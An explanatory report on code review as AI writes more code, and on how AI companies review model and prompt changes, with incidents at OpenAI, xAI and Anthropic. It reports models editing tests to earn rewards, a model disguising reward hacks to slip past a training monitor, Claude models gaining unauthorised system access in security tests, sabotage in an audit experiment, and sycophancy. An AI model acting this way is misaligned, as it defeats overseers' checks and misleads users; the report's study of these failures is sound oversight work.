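Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed these files. In 71.9% of them, nobody raised a substantive point about the instructions. From the rest, the researchers collected reviewers' concerns and checked that they were valid. They then gave three AI reviewers 446 of the pull requests and access to the whole code base, and counted how many of 1,912 human concerns each AI reviewer raised.

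| AI reviewer | Human concerns recovered |
|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 25 (1.3%) |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 62 (3.2%) |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 (3.9%) |
| All three combined | 132 (6.9%) |

Human reviewers' most common concern was missing information, such as a command the agent would need. They raised 648 concerns of this kind, and the best of the three AI reviewers identified 27 of them. None of the three identified any of the 38 concerns about files, commands or practices that had never existed in the project. They did somewhat better on errors they could check against the code, such as commands that would not run.

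Yang, He and Zhou suggest two reasons for the poor results. Many concerns depend on what the project's developers want, which may not be in the files. An AI reviewer may also load the instruction file as part of its own instructions and follow the rules it is supposed to question. Low effort also explains some of the misses. About a third of Codex's reviews were very short and did not discuss the instructions.

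The study measured only what share of human reviewers' concerns the AI reviewers also raised, so an AI reviewer got no credit for finding a valid problem that people had missed. The result therefore does not mean that 96% to 99% of what the AI reviewers wrote was useless. Each system ran only once, and a comment counted only if it raised the same concern as a human reviewer. A second human reviewer would probably also have raised different points from the first, but the study did not measure how different. Still, among the concerns that all three systems missed and whose outcome was known, project authors acted on 71%, so many of the missed points mattered.

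### Why there is no single accuracy figure

One reviewer's work on one set of changes can produce very different percentages, depending on what is measured. Suppose a team gives an AI reviewer 100 changes, 20 of which contain one serious fault each. The reviewer makes 60 comments. Ten identify serious faults, 30 make useful smaller suggestions and 20 are wrong. The team acts on 24 of the comments. The reviewer rejects 14 changes, including 10 of the faulty ones.

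| Measure | Calculation | Result | Similar measure used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious faults found | 10 of 20 | 50% | Pereira and colleagues |
| Useful comments | 40 of 60 | 67% | Pereira and colleagues |
| Comments that led to a change | 24 of 60 | 40% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Correct changes rejected | 4 of 80 | 5% | Shen and colleagues |
| Accepted changes still faulty | 10 of 86 | 12% | Shen and colleagues |

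All five figures are correct, but they measure different things. A developer deciding whether to read the comments needs to know how many are useful, while someone responsible for a release needs to know how many faults remain, and an average of the five would give neither number.

Studies that use the same measure can also get different results because they test different things. GPT-5-mini found about 34% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 at its best setting and about 44% in CRBugBench. The bugs, the instructions and the access to code all differed, so the gap doesn't show that the model improved. The planted-flaw experiments with human reviewers also used different code, so their results can't show whether people or AI systems review better.

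Yang, He and colleagues recommend that teams build a test from past bugs in their own code and repeat it as models change. If the team also includes changes that caused no trouble and checks whether each of the AI reviewer's comments is correct, the test can measure both the faults the reviewer misses and the time its mistakes would waste.

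## Can review keep pace when AI writes most of the code?

Review has not kept pace so far. At companies that adopted AI coding agents, people put more work into review, yet each change took longer to get approved. Companies can reduce the workload by having people read less, but whatever they skip goes without human review.

### How much code AI writes

AI companies report some of the highest figures. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. Citing the filing, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude now writes about 90% of its own code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

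Suppose an engineer who contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024 now contributes 45 times as much, or 4,500 lines a day. Code volume is a poor measure of useful work, but reviewers have to read all of it. One person would need 30 hours to read a day's code at Fagan's recommended speed for systems code, or more than eight hours at the speed of the Aetna inspection teams. Every engineer would then need at least one full-time reader.

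Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from the same month, likewise finds that AI is automating parts of AI research while people remain involved. Google's figure is compatible with Anthropic's because code that an agent writes under an engineer's direction counts as AI-written in Anthropic's measure and as involving a person in Google's. Neither figure measures how many changes received independent review, because the person who steers a change is closer to its author than to its reviewer.

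### Why a small increase can cause a long delay

Suppose a team can review 10 changes a day. If 8 arrive each day, a change takes half a day on average to get through review, including the wait. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two days. The standard formula for a simple queue is:

average delay in days = 1 / (changes the team can review per day − changes that arrive per day)

| Changes arriving per day | Average delay | Average number waiting or in review |
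|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 12 | Keeps growing | 2 more every day |

The delay rises so steeply because work arrives unevenly. Reviewers who run out of changes to review on a quiet day can't save that time for a busy one, and a team that is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear a backlog.

The formula assumes that changes arrive at random, that review times vary widely, and that the team handles one change at a time from a single queue. If every review took the same time, the delay with 9.5 arrivals would be about one day instead of two. If half the team knows only one part of the code and half knows only the other, changes wait in two separate queues. Each group can review 5 changes a day and receives 4.75, so the average delay doubles from two days to four.

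If a team can review 10 changes a day but 12 arrive, its backlog grows by 10 changes every five-day week until the team skips or shortens some reviews. At 10 reviews per eight-hour day, each review can take 48 minutes. To handle 12 arrivals a day with an average delay of half a day, the team needs capacity for 14 reviews a day, which leaves 34 minutes for each.

### What happened when companies adopted agents

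Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured these effects with data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. They compared changes at firms that had adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet done so. This method assumes that, without the tools, both groups would have changed in similar ways.

The August version covered 718 firms. Coding agents increased pull requests by 23%, but finished work did not rise significantly, and the data ruled out a rise of more than 12%. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a November update that covers 655 firms through August 2026.

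| Measure | Change after a firm adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Review comments per change | +38.6% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The amount of code rose by 44%, so reviewers spent about as much effort per line as before. This is a rough comparison of separate estimates, but it counts against the common belief that most teams have started approving AI-written code without reading it. Woodruff held that belief and withdrew it after reading the study.

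Woodruff now describes review as a safeguard that works under heavy load. On this view, completed tasks rose much less than pull requests because reviewers caught faults and sent changes back. That probably explains part of the gap, but splitting one task into several small pull requests would produce the same pattern. The steady number of bug reports is encouraging but not conclusive. As Woodruff notes, firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and the study has no data on outages.

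*Agentic Code Review* cites less reassuring data from the analytics vendor Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Code churn, a measure of how much code developers rewrite or delete, rose by 861% as teams moved from low to high AI use. Higher churn doesn't necessarily mean more faults, because agents also make it easy to rewrite code that works, but someone may have to review each new version.

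In open-source projects, AI agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the developer who gave the agent its task counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that this developer alone examined 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. It is better not to count this developer as independent, because one who described the task wrongly is likely to approve code that follows the wrong description.

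The same data show an improvement over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues cite another study that found the opposite trend among individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less as time went on.

### What developers say about their own reviews

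LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports the results. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits if managers believe human reviewers are overloaded.

Forty-five percent of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. More said review had slowed since they adopted AI (38%) than said it had sped up (25%), which fits the Jellyfish data. Two thirds said pull requests had grown larger.

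The answers also suggest that reading a change does not guarantee understanding it. Although 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, only 26% were very confident that they understood it as thoroughly as human-written code. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system.

At 47% of respondents' organisations, AI agents review code they wrote themselves. 74% of respondents said someone always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. That check removes false alarms, but it can't find faults the AI reviewer missed. The earlier tests of AI reviewers suggest that they miss many faults, especially when the same model wrote the code.

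### How shallow review weakens later review

Agarwal and colleagues tried to explain why AI might make review better in one team and worse in another. They collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, kept the relevant ones from 2025 and 2026, and drew a random sample of 3,100. A language model labelled the claims in each document and attached a supporting quotation to every label. The researchers then used the labels to manually build a causal theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships.

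Most of the paths in the theory go through two factors, the reviewers' skill and the depth of review, meaning how much attention a reviewer gives a change. AI-written code reduces that attention in several ways. There is more of it, so reviewers hurry and get tired. It also looks polished, so they expect fewer faults. And there may be nobody who can explain why the code works as it does, so the reviewer has to work out its purpose. But reviewers who distrust AI-written code read it more slowly and catch more faults.

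Shallow review can then make later reviews harder. Suppose a developer approves a change that makes a coding assistant read large files in pieces, after checking only that the tests pass. A month later, an agent changes how the assistant searches those files. Because the developer never learned how the first change works, they take longer to review the second or review it less thoroughly. Agarwal and colleagues call this missing knowledge comprehension debt. Developers who write less code themselves may also lose the skill they need to judge other people's code.

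Lost understanding of the code could reduce a team's review capacity just as demand rises. Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the Jellyfish data. If lost understanding cuts the example team's capacity from 10 changes a day to 9.6, the average delay with 9.5 arrivals a day rises from two days to 10.

Agarwal and colleagues did not test the theory, which is a set of hypotheses. Many of the sources come from people with strong opinions or companies with products to sell, and AI may have written some. The theory predicts that a heavier load makes reviews shallower, but review effort per line appears to have held steady at the Jellyfish firms. Both could be right if those firms moved people from coding to review. They can't do that indefinitely, and the data do not show how well their reviewers understood the code they approved.

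### Are the faults themselves different?

Reviewers learned their habits on human-written code, and AI-written code may fail in different ways. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 pairs of functions in three programming languages. They took human-written functions from open-source projects and had AI models write their own versions from each function's written description. They then used automated tools to search the human and AI versions for defects and security weaknesses.

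The AI versions were about half as long as the human-written ones and had about half as many branches. In Python and Java, they had more security findings, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, the human-written code had more high-severity findings. A reviewer therefore can't reliably judge security risk across these languages by whether AI wrote the code or by how short and simple it is.

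The comparison has limitations. Automated tools can flag harmless code and miss real faults. The models were given only a description, while a coding agent can read the whole project, and most of the models are now old. Improta and colleagues also tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks and found security weaknesses in about a third of its answers. The tasks came from a set chosen because it tends to produce problems, so the rate for ordinary code is probably lower.

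### Sorting changes by the damage they could do

In risk-based review, a team checks changes more carefully the more harm they could do. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules, database structure or interfaces shared between teams should go to an engineer who owns that area, regardless of who or what wrote the code. Sorting changes by risk doesn't by itself reduce the amount of reading, but it directs the most careful reading to the changes that need it.

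Reviewing only selected changes saves people time. Gill says most of CodeRabbit's low-risk changes reach users without human review. An engineer who releases risky changes without asking for review loses this freedom until their record improves. In the queue example, if 12 changes arrive each day and 40% skip human review, 7.2 still need it, and the average delay is about a third of a day instead of growing without limit. Agarwal and colleagues report that practitioners expect such rules to shorten delays, and expect rules that send every change to a person to lengthen them.

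No human reviews the changes the team has labelled low-risk, including those it has labelled wrongly. In the example, 1,200 changes skip review in a year of 250 working days. If 2% of them are dangerous, 24 dangerous changes reach users without a human having read them. Such mistakes are easy to make. CrowdStrike's faulty file was configuration data, which the company had exempted from its staged releases. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

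Teams can reduce these errors by having software assign the risk level based on the files and permissions a change affects, rather than the author's description. They can also fully review a random sample of the exempted changes. A sample of 60 would be 5% of the year's total. If it contained no faults, the fault rate could still be as high as 5% by the 3/n rule, or 60 faulty changes a year, so a small sample can reveal a serious problem but can't rule one out.

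### Smaller changes and written specifications

Woodruff recommends that authors generate half as much code, limit the size of each change, and review their own generated code first. Generating less code directly reduces the reading, while smaller changes mainly reduce the wait. If the team splits each of its 9.5 daily changes into halves that arrive separately and take half as long to review, the average delay for each half falls from two days to one. The total reading stays the same, and someone still has to check how the halves work together.

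A specification, written before an agent starts coding, states what the code must do. Eisele (2026) argues in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap* that work with agents needs enough specification to make correctness checkable. The specification for the file-reading change might require the rejoined pieces to match the original exactly, even if the file is empty. The reviewer can then compare the code with a stated purpose instead of guessing at one. But a specification can be wrong or leave out a case, and code that follows it will have the same fault. A person should therefore review the specification at least as carefully as the code.

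### Tests and machine-checked proofs

*AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026) advises code authors to attach evidence to every change, such as test results and a record of manual checks. Reviewers can then concentrate on risk and intent. Automated tests are easy to repeat and catch many regressions before anyone reads the code. However, they check only the behaviour they cover, and an agent that writes both the code and its tests may build the same misreading of the task into both. All the wrong patches in the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues had passed the benchmark's tests.

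A machine-checked proof covers every case its statement describes. Someone writes the requirement in a formal language, and a person or an AI system writes a proof that the code meets it. A small, well-tested program then checks each step. For the file-reading change, the proof could show that the pieces rejoin correctly for every possible file and piece size, while tests can try only some of them. Because the checker rejects any invalid step, nobody has to read the proof or trust the AI system that wrote it.

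People still have to read the formal requirement, which may be harder to read than ordinary code. The proof covers only what the requirement mentions. If an older function in another file still expects the whole text, the proof would not reveal it unless the requirement covered that function. The proof also depends on assumptions about the hardware and outside software. And nobody knows how to write a formal requirement for much of what an AI system does, such as giving a helpful answer.

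### Could faster AI review and repair offset the volume?

The optimistic case is that AI can speed up review and repair as much as it speeds up coding. An AI review takes minutes and costs little, and a company can run thousands at once. AI reviewers are also improving quickly, as the CRBugBench tests showed. After release, agents can monitor the software for faults and write repairs at any hour.

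The formula for expected harm shows how much a company would need to improve. The first row below repeats the figures for the invented company from earlier, where 1% of changes are faulty.

| Changes per week | Faulty changes that review misses | Hours to detect and correct each | Hours of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 72 | 144 |
| 2,000 | 40% | 72 | 576 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 36 | 144 |
| 22,500 | 4% | 16 | 144 |

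A fourfold increase in changes does no extra harm if the company halves both the miss rate and the delay, which seems achievable. In the last row, there are 45 times as many changes, in line with the growth in code per engineer at Anthropic, and the miss rate has to be 4%. The AI reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested accepted at least 45% of wrong patches. If the company used a reviewer that missed 45% of faults, its other checks would have to catch about 91% of those to bring the miss rate down to 4%.

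Correction also becomes harder at that volume. At 22,500 changes a week, about 2,100 more arrive during the 16 hours before the company corrects a fault. Engineers have to work out which change caused the fault, and some of the later changes may depend on the faulty one, so they can't simply restore the earlier version. They can avoid this problem if the faulty function has a feature flag. Each repair is also another change that may be faulty.

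Companies have a strong financial reason to speed up review. Woodruff reports that, in Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays slow and by 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding. But Woodruff warns that managers could make review look faster than it is, for example by approving more changes automatically or setting targets for how soon a change is merged. The time to approval would fall whether the speed-up was real or only apparent. Counting escaped faults would help a company tell the difference, but only 22% of the LeadDev respondents said their organisations do so.

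## How are changes to models and prompts reviewed, and why do faulty ones pass?

Reviewers can predict much of what a change to ordinary code will do by reading it. Nobody can do this with model weights, and although a new line in a system prompt is easy to read, its effect is hard to predict. AI companies therefore review changes to models and prompts mainly by checking what goes into training and testing how the new version behaves. In the cases that companies have explained publicly, faulty changes usually passed because no test covered the fault, someone bypassed the review, or managers trusted good figures more than testers' doubts.

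### Why nobody can review weights by reading them

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot with 10 billion weights on a few thousand polite replies. A comparison of the old and new weights could list 10 billion changes, most of them tiny. Each weight contributes a little to many behaviours, and its effect depends on the others, so no single weight represents politeness.

Reviewers also can't reliably judge a change's effects by its size. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites research showing that fine-tuned models' weights stay very close to those of the originals. Yet a short round of fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o give malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

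A system prompt is ordinary text, so reviewers can see what has changed. But an instruction to keep answers short looks harmless, and only tests can show whether it makes a coding assistant perform worse.

### Reviewing training data and reward signals

Reviewers can examine a training change before it produces any weights. They check whether the examples show the intended behaviour and whether the reward signals score it correctly. One common fault is a reward hack, a way for the model to earn a high score without doing the task. For example, a model that earns points when a program passes its tests might edit the tests.

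Anthropic described its review process in an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Before training, the company checks the tasks and their scoring for possible reward hacks and for instructions that conflict with the rewards. It has found numerous problems this way but missed some, and it has not measured what share it catches. During training, an automated monitor checks the model's attempts at the tasks for bad behaviour.

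Anthropic tested the monitor on known faults. It reliably flagged all the data sets that earlier research had linked to emergent misalignment, and flagged about 90% of the reward hacks often enough to count as a severe problem. The misses included cases where a model did only the graded part of a task, and one where it stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it.

Mythos Preview then tried to disguise hacks that the monitor had caught. With one attempt per hack, it never got any below the threshold for a severe problem. With up to 50 attempts per hack and access to the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded with about 40% of the hacks. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) likewise showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

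Screening the data can't reveal a mistake in the training software. Anthropic tries to hide a model's written reasoning from the code that calculates its rewards. If the reasoning affects the reward, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make monitors that read it less useful. A technical error exposed the reasoning to this code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

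Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second independent incident of its kind. Its criticism of Anthropic's processes is hard to dismiss, because a check on what the reward code could read would have caught the error regardless of the training data. According to Webull, Anthropic later estimated that reasoning had leaked into rewards in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and introduced controls meant to reduce this to below 0.1%.

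A reward signal can also have a fault that nobody thinks to check for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which did not seem alarming. The cause became clearer only after GPT-5.4, when staff found that an optional style called Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in all others.

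OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the data sets, the reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words. The words had also spread to responses in other styles, and some of those responses probably became training examples for later models. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to suppress the words in Codex with a prompt instruction.

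The goblins did little harm, but a reward that slightly favours flattery or false confidence could spread those habits in the same way. The comparison that exposed the goblins would also expose these habits, but only if someone suspected them.

### Testing the new version's behaviour

After training a new version of a model, developers give it and the current version the same tasks and compare the results. A poor result blocks the release only if the company has decided that it should. In early 2025, the safety evaluations that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also measured invented facts and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches.

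A test also loses its value if developers train the model to pass it, because the score improves even if the model behaves as badly as before in other situations. Anthropic tries to prevent this by using separate material at each stage of a repair. When an audit or a user's experience reveals a fault, staff build a simple test that reproduces it and use that test to compare possible repairs. They write the training data for the repair separately and don't train the model against the original audit, so they can still use the audit to check the result.

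Audits can look for bad intentions as well as bad answers. In a January 2026 experiment at Anthropic, a person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models, identified all three that overtly tried to sabotage the company's work, and did not flag the two harmless ones. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and the experiment did not test covert sabotage.

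*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without breaking the rules.

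Experienced staff who try out an update by hand can find faults that nobody has written a test for. But their findings are opinions, such as a sense that the answers have become strange, and these are easy to set aside when every number looks good. A trial on a small share of users produces precise numbers, but only for what the company decided to measure. Someone then has to weigh all this evidence and decide whether to release the update.

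### Comparing the insides of two models

Model diffing compares the internal activity of two models to find what has changed. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A crosscoder learns to describe the activations of both models with one shared set of features, each of which may correspond to a recognisable subject or behaviour. Features that appear in only one model are candidates for closer inspection.

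Model diffing could help reviewers by pointing to changes nobody thought to test. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), comparisons between original and fine-tuned models have helped to explain emergent misalignment and models with hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour. The paper extends the method to models with different architectures, which is useful because a new release often has a different architecture from the model it replaces. Its modified crosscoder was better than a standard one at isolating features that only one model had.

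Another advantage is that different kinds of bad training may leave a similar internal sign. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which models misaligned by different data converged on a shared internal pattern. If that holds for the largest models, developers could check every candidate model for the pattern. The paper itself investigates the next step, tracing a harmful answer to the training examples that caused it. It checks whether training on the harmful answer and training on the suspect examples would push the weights in similar directions.

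A related method exaggerates the difference between two models' outputs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cites Aranguri and McGrath, who used it to bring out rare, undesired behaviour. Before a model chooses its next word, it gives every possible word a score. In a simple version of the method, testers calculate:

amplified score = new score + a × (new score − old score)

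Suppose a model has to choose between a harmless word and a harmful one. The harmful word scores 7 points lower in the old version, for a probability of 0.09%, and 5 points lower in the new version, for a probability of 0.67%. With a = 2, the gap shrinks to 5 − 2 × (7 − 5) = 1 point, and the probability rises to 27%. Testers would see the harmful word about once in four attempts instead of once in 150. They would then have to check how often it appears in the real model, because the method also exaggerates harmless differences.

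These methods are still mainly research tools. Narrow fine-tuning may leave clear traces, but a product update combines many adjustments and could produce a long list of differences, most of them intended. People would still have to decide which matter. None of the three companies in the cases below credits model diffing with finding its fault.

### GPT-4o: good figures outweighed the testers' unease

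In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins to release the update |
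| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is behaving badly, and edits the system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | A full rollback begins |
| Tuesday, April 29 | The rollback finishes after about 24 hours |

The update combined adjustments for user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI initially thought that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One adjustment added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

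Adjustments that each pass review can still fail in combination, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and training compares an honest answer with a flattering one. The honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The total score is a weighted average of the two signals, and each of three adjustments lowers the main signal's weight by 0.1.

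| Adjustments made | Weight of main signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Any one | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Training would still favour the honest answer with any one of the three adjustments alone, but would begin to favour flattery with all three together. OpenAI's staff could detect this only by testing the combined model for flattery.

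OpenAI tested the combined model, but its release checks included no evaluation for sycophancy, even though the company discouraged it in its written principles and staff were already studying related problems. Results from the other evaluations and the A/B test generally looked good. However, the A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. A model that has learned to win approval in training will probably win it in a trial too, so the A/B test was not an independent check. A larger trial could have produced the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence.

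Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and the positive results, and it launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Many users noticed the fault within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. The prompt edit on Sunday night quickly reduced much of the harm. The rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

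### Grok: two bypassed reviews and some forgotten instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

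xAI let users see Grok's prompt, and several of them found the new line. The company then removed it immediately. Babuschkin argued that "the system is working as it should". The open prompt did help users to find the fault, but software that required a second person's approval could have blocked the change before it affected any answers.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated things like a baseball player's salary. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said that whoever made the change had bypassed its review process. Three months after the February incident, someone with access could evidently still change the prompt without approval.

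The July fault came from a code change instead of a prompt edit. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code that Grok relied on brought back deprecated instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Staff saw the bad answers the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

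To find the cause, engineers used ablation, removing parts of the instructions and observing what changed. They blamed three lines, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo hateful posts when it should have refused.

xAI's explanation does not mention any review of the July update. Even a careful reviewer could have missed the fault if the code change merely activated instructions stored elsewhere. Reviewers of a prompt need to see the complete text that reaches the model after the software has assembled it. A short test with hostile posts might also have exposed the fault before release.

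### Claude Code: three changes that looked like one decline

In March 2026 users began to complain that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Live in 2026 | Days | Why it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | 34 | Tests showed slightly worse results, and staff accepted them in return for speed |
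| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | 15 | Reviewers and tests missed it |
| Word limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | 4 | The chosen tests showed no decline |

Anthropic lowered the default effort setting because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests correctly showed a small loss of quality and a large gain in speed, but Anthropic wrongly assumed that users would accept this trade-off. Users could change the setting, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.

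The bug came from an attempt to save users money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The assistant kept working but became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster.

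The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, tests of individual functions and of the whole program, and automated verification. Anthropic's own staff also used it without noticing the bug. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so short tests could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

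Afterwards, Anthropic had its AI reviewer examine the faulty pull requests again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the code repositories needed for context, while Opus 4.6 did not. This fits other evidence that AI reviewers need to see more than the changed lines. But the test covered only one bug, and the company chose the repositories after learning where the problem was. The test also did not measure how often the reviewer would raise false alarms on ordinary changes.

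The word limit in the prompt was 25 words between tool calls, and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline. When staff later removed prompt lines one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop that small is easy to miss because detecting a fall in the success rate from 70% to 67% takes about 3,800 tasks per version, by the approximation used for canary releases. Fewer may be enough if both versions attempt the same tasks.

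The effort setting and the bug overlapped for 12 days, and each change affected a different group of users. Together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

Anthropic's early response made things worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, writes that the company's first communications implied that nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejects the charge that it was not transparent. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, and called the month-long wait for an explanation "crummy". His figure combined defects, security problems and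 task completion, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 3%, which measured the effect of one prompt line on one test.

### Who noticed, and how long did correction take?

The next table compares the seven faulty changes. "Blind" means that the review took place but could not detect the fault.

| Fault | What happened to review | Who noticed | Time to detect | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
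| GPT-4o sycophancy | Tests blind, testers overruled | Users and staff | About 2 days after full release | Prompt edit the same night, rollback about 2 days later |
| Grok, February | Bypassed | Users, who read the prompt | Not reported | Immediate, once users pointed it out |
| Grok, May | Bypassed | Users | Within hours | Not reported |
| Grok, July | Absent or blind | Users and staff | Overnight | Disabled 16 hours after the update |
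| Claude Code, effort setting | Loss of quality seen but misjudged | Users | Soon after release | 34 days in total |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Blind | Users | More than a week to find the cause | 15 days in total |
| Claude Code, word limit | Blind | Staff, while investigating complaints | Up to 4 days | Immediate, once found |

Users found, or helped find, almost every fault. They are a poor safeguard because they notice a fault only after it has affected them, but they try far more situations than any test set covers. They notice crude faults more easily than subtle ones. Antisemitic posts were obvious overnight, but users could mistake a coding assistant becoming somewhat more forgetful for normal variation in its performance.

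The fixes also depended on what users could see. In February, Grok's users could quote the exact line that caused the problem, so xAI could delete it at once. Anthropic had to find the causes itself because Claude Code's users could only describe symptoms.

The companies removed faulty prompt lines quickly once they had identified them. OpenAI took about a day to replace a model. Most of the delay in the Claude Code cases came from recognising the fault or, with the effort setting, from deciding that the setting was a fault.

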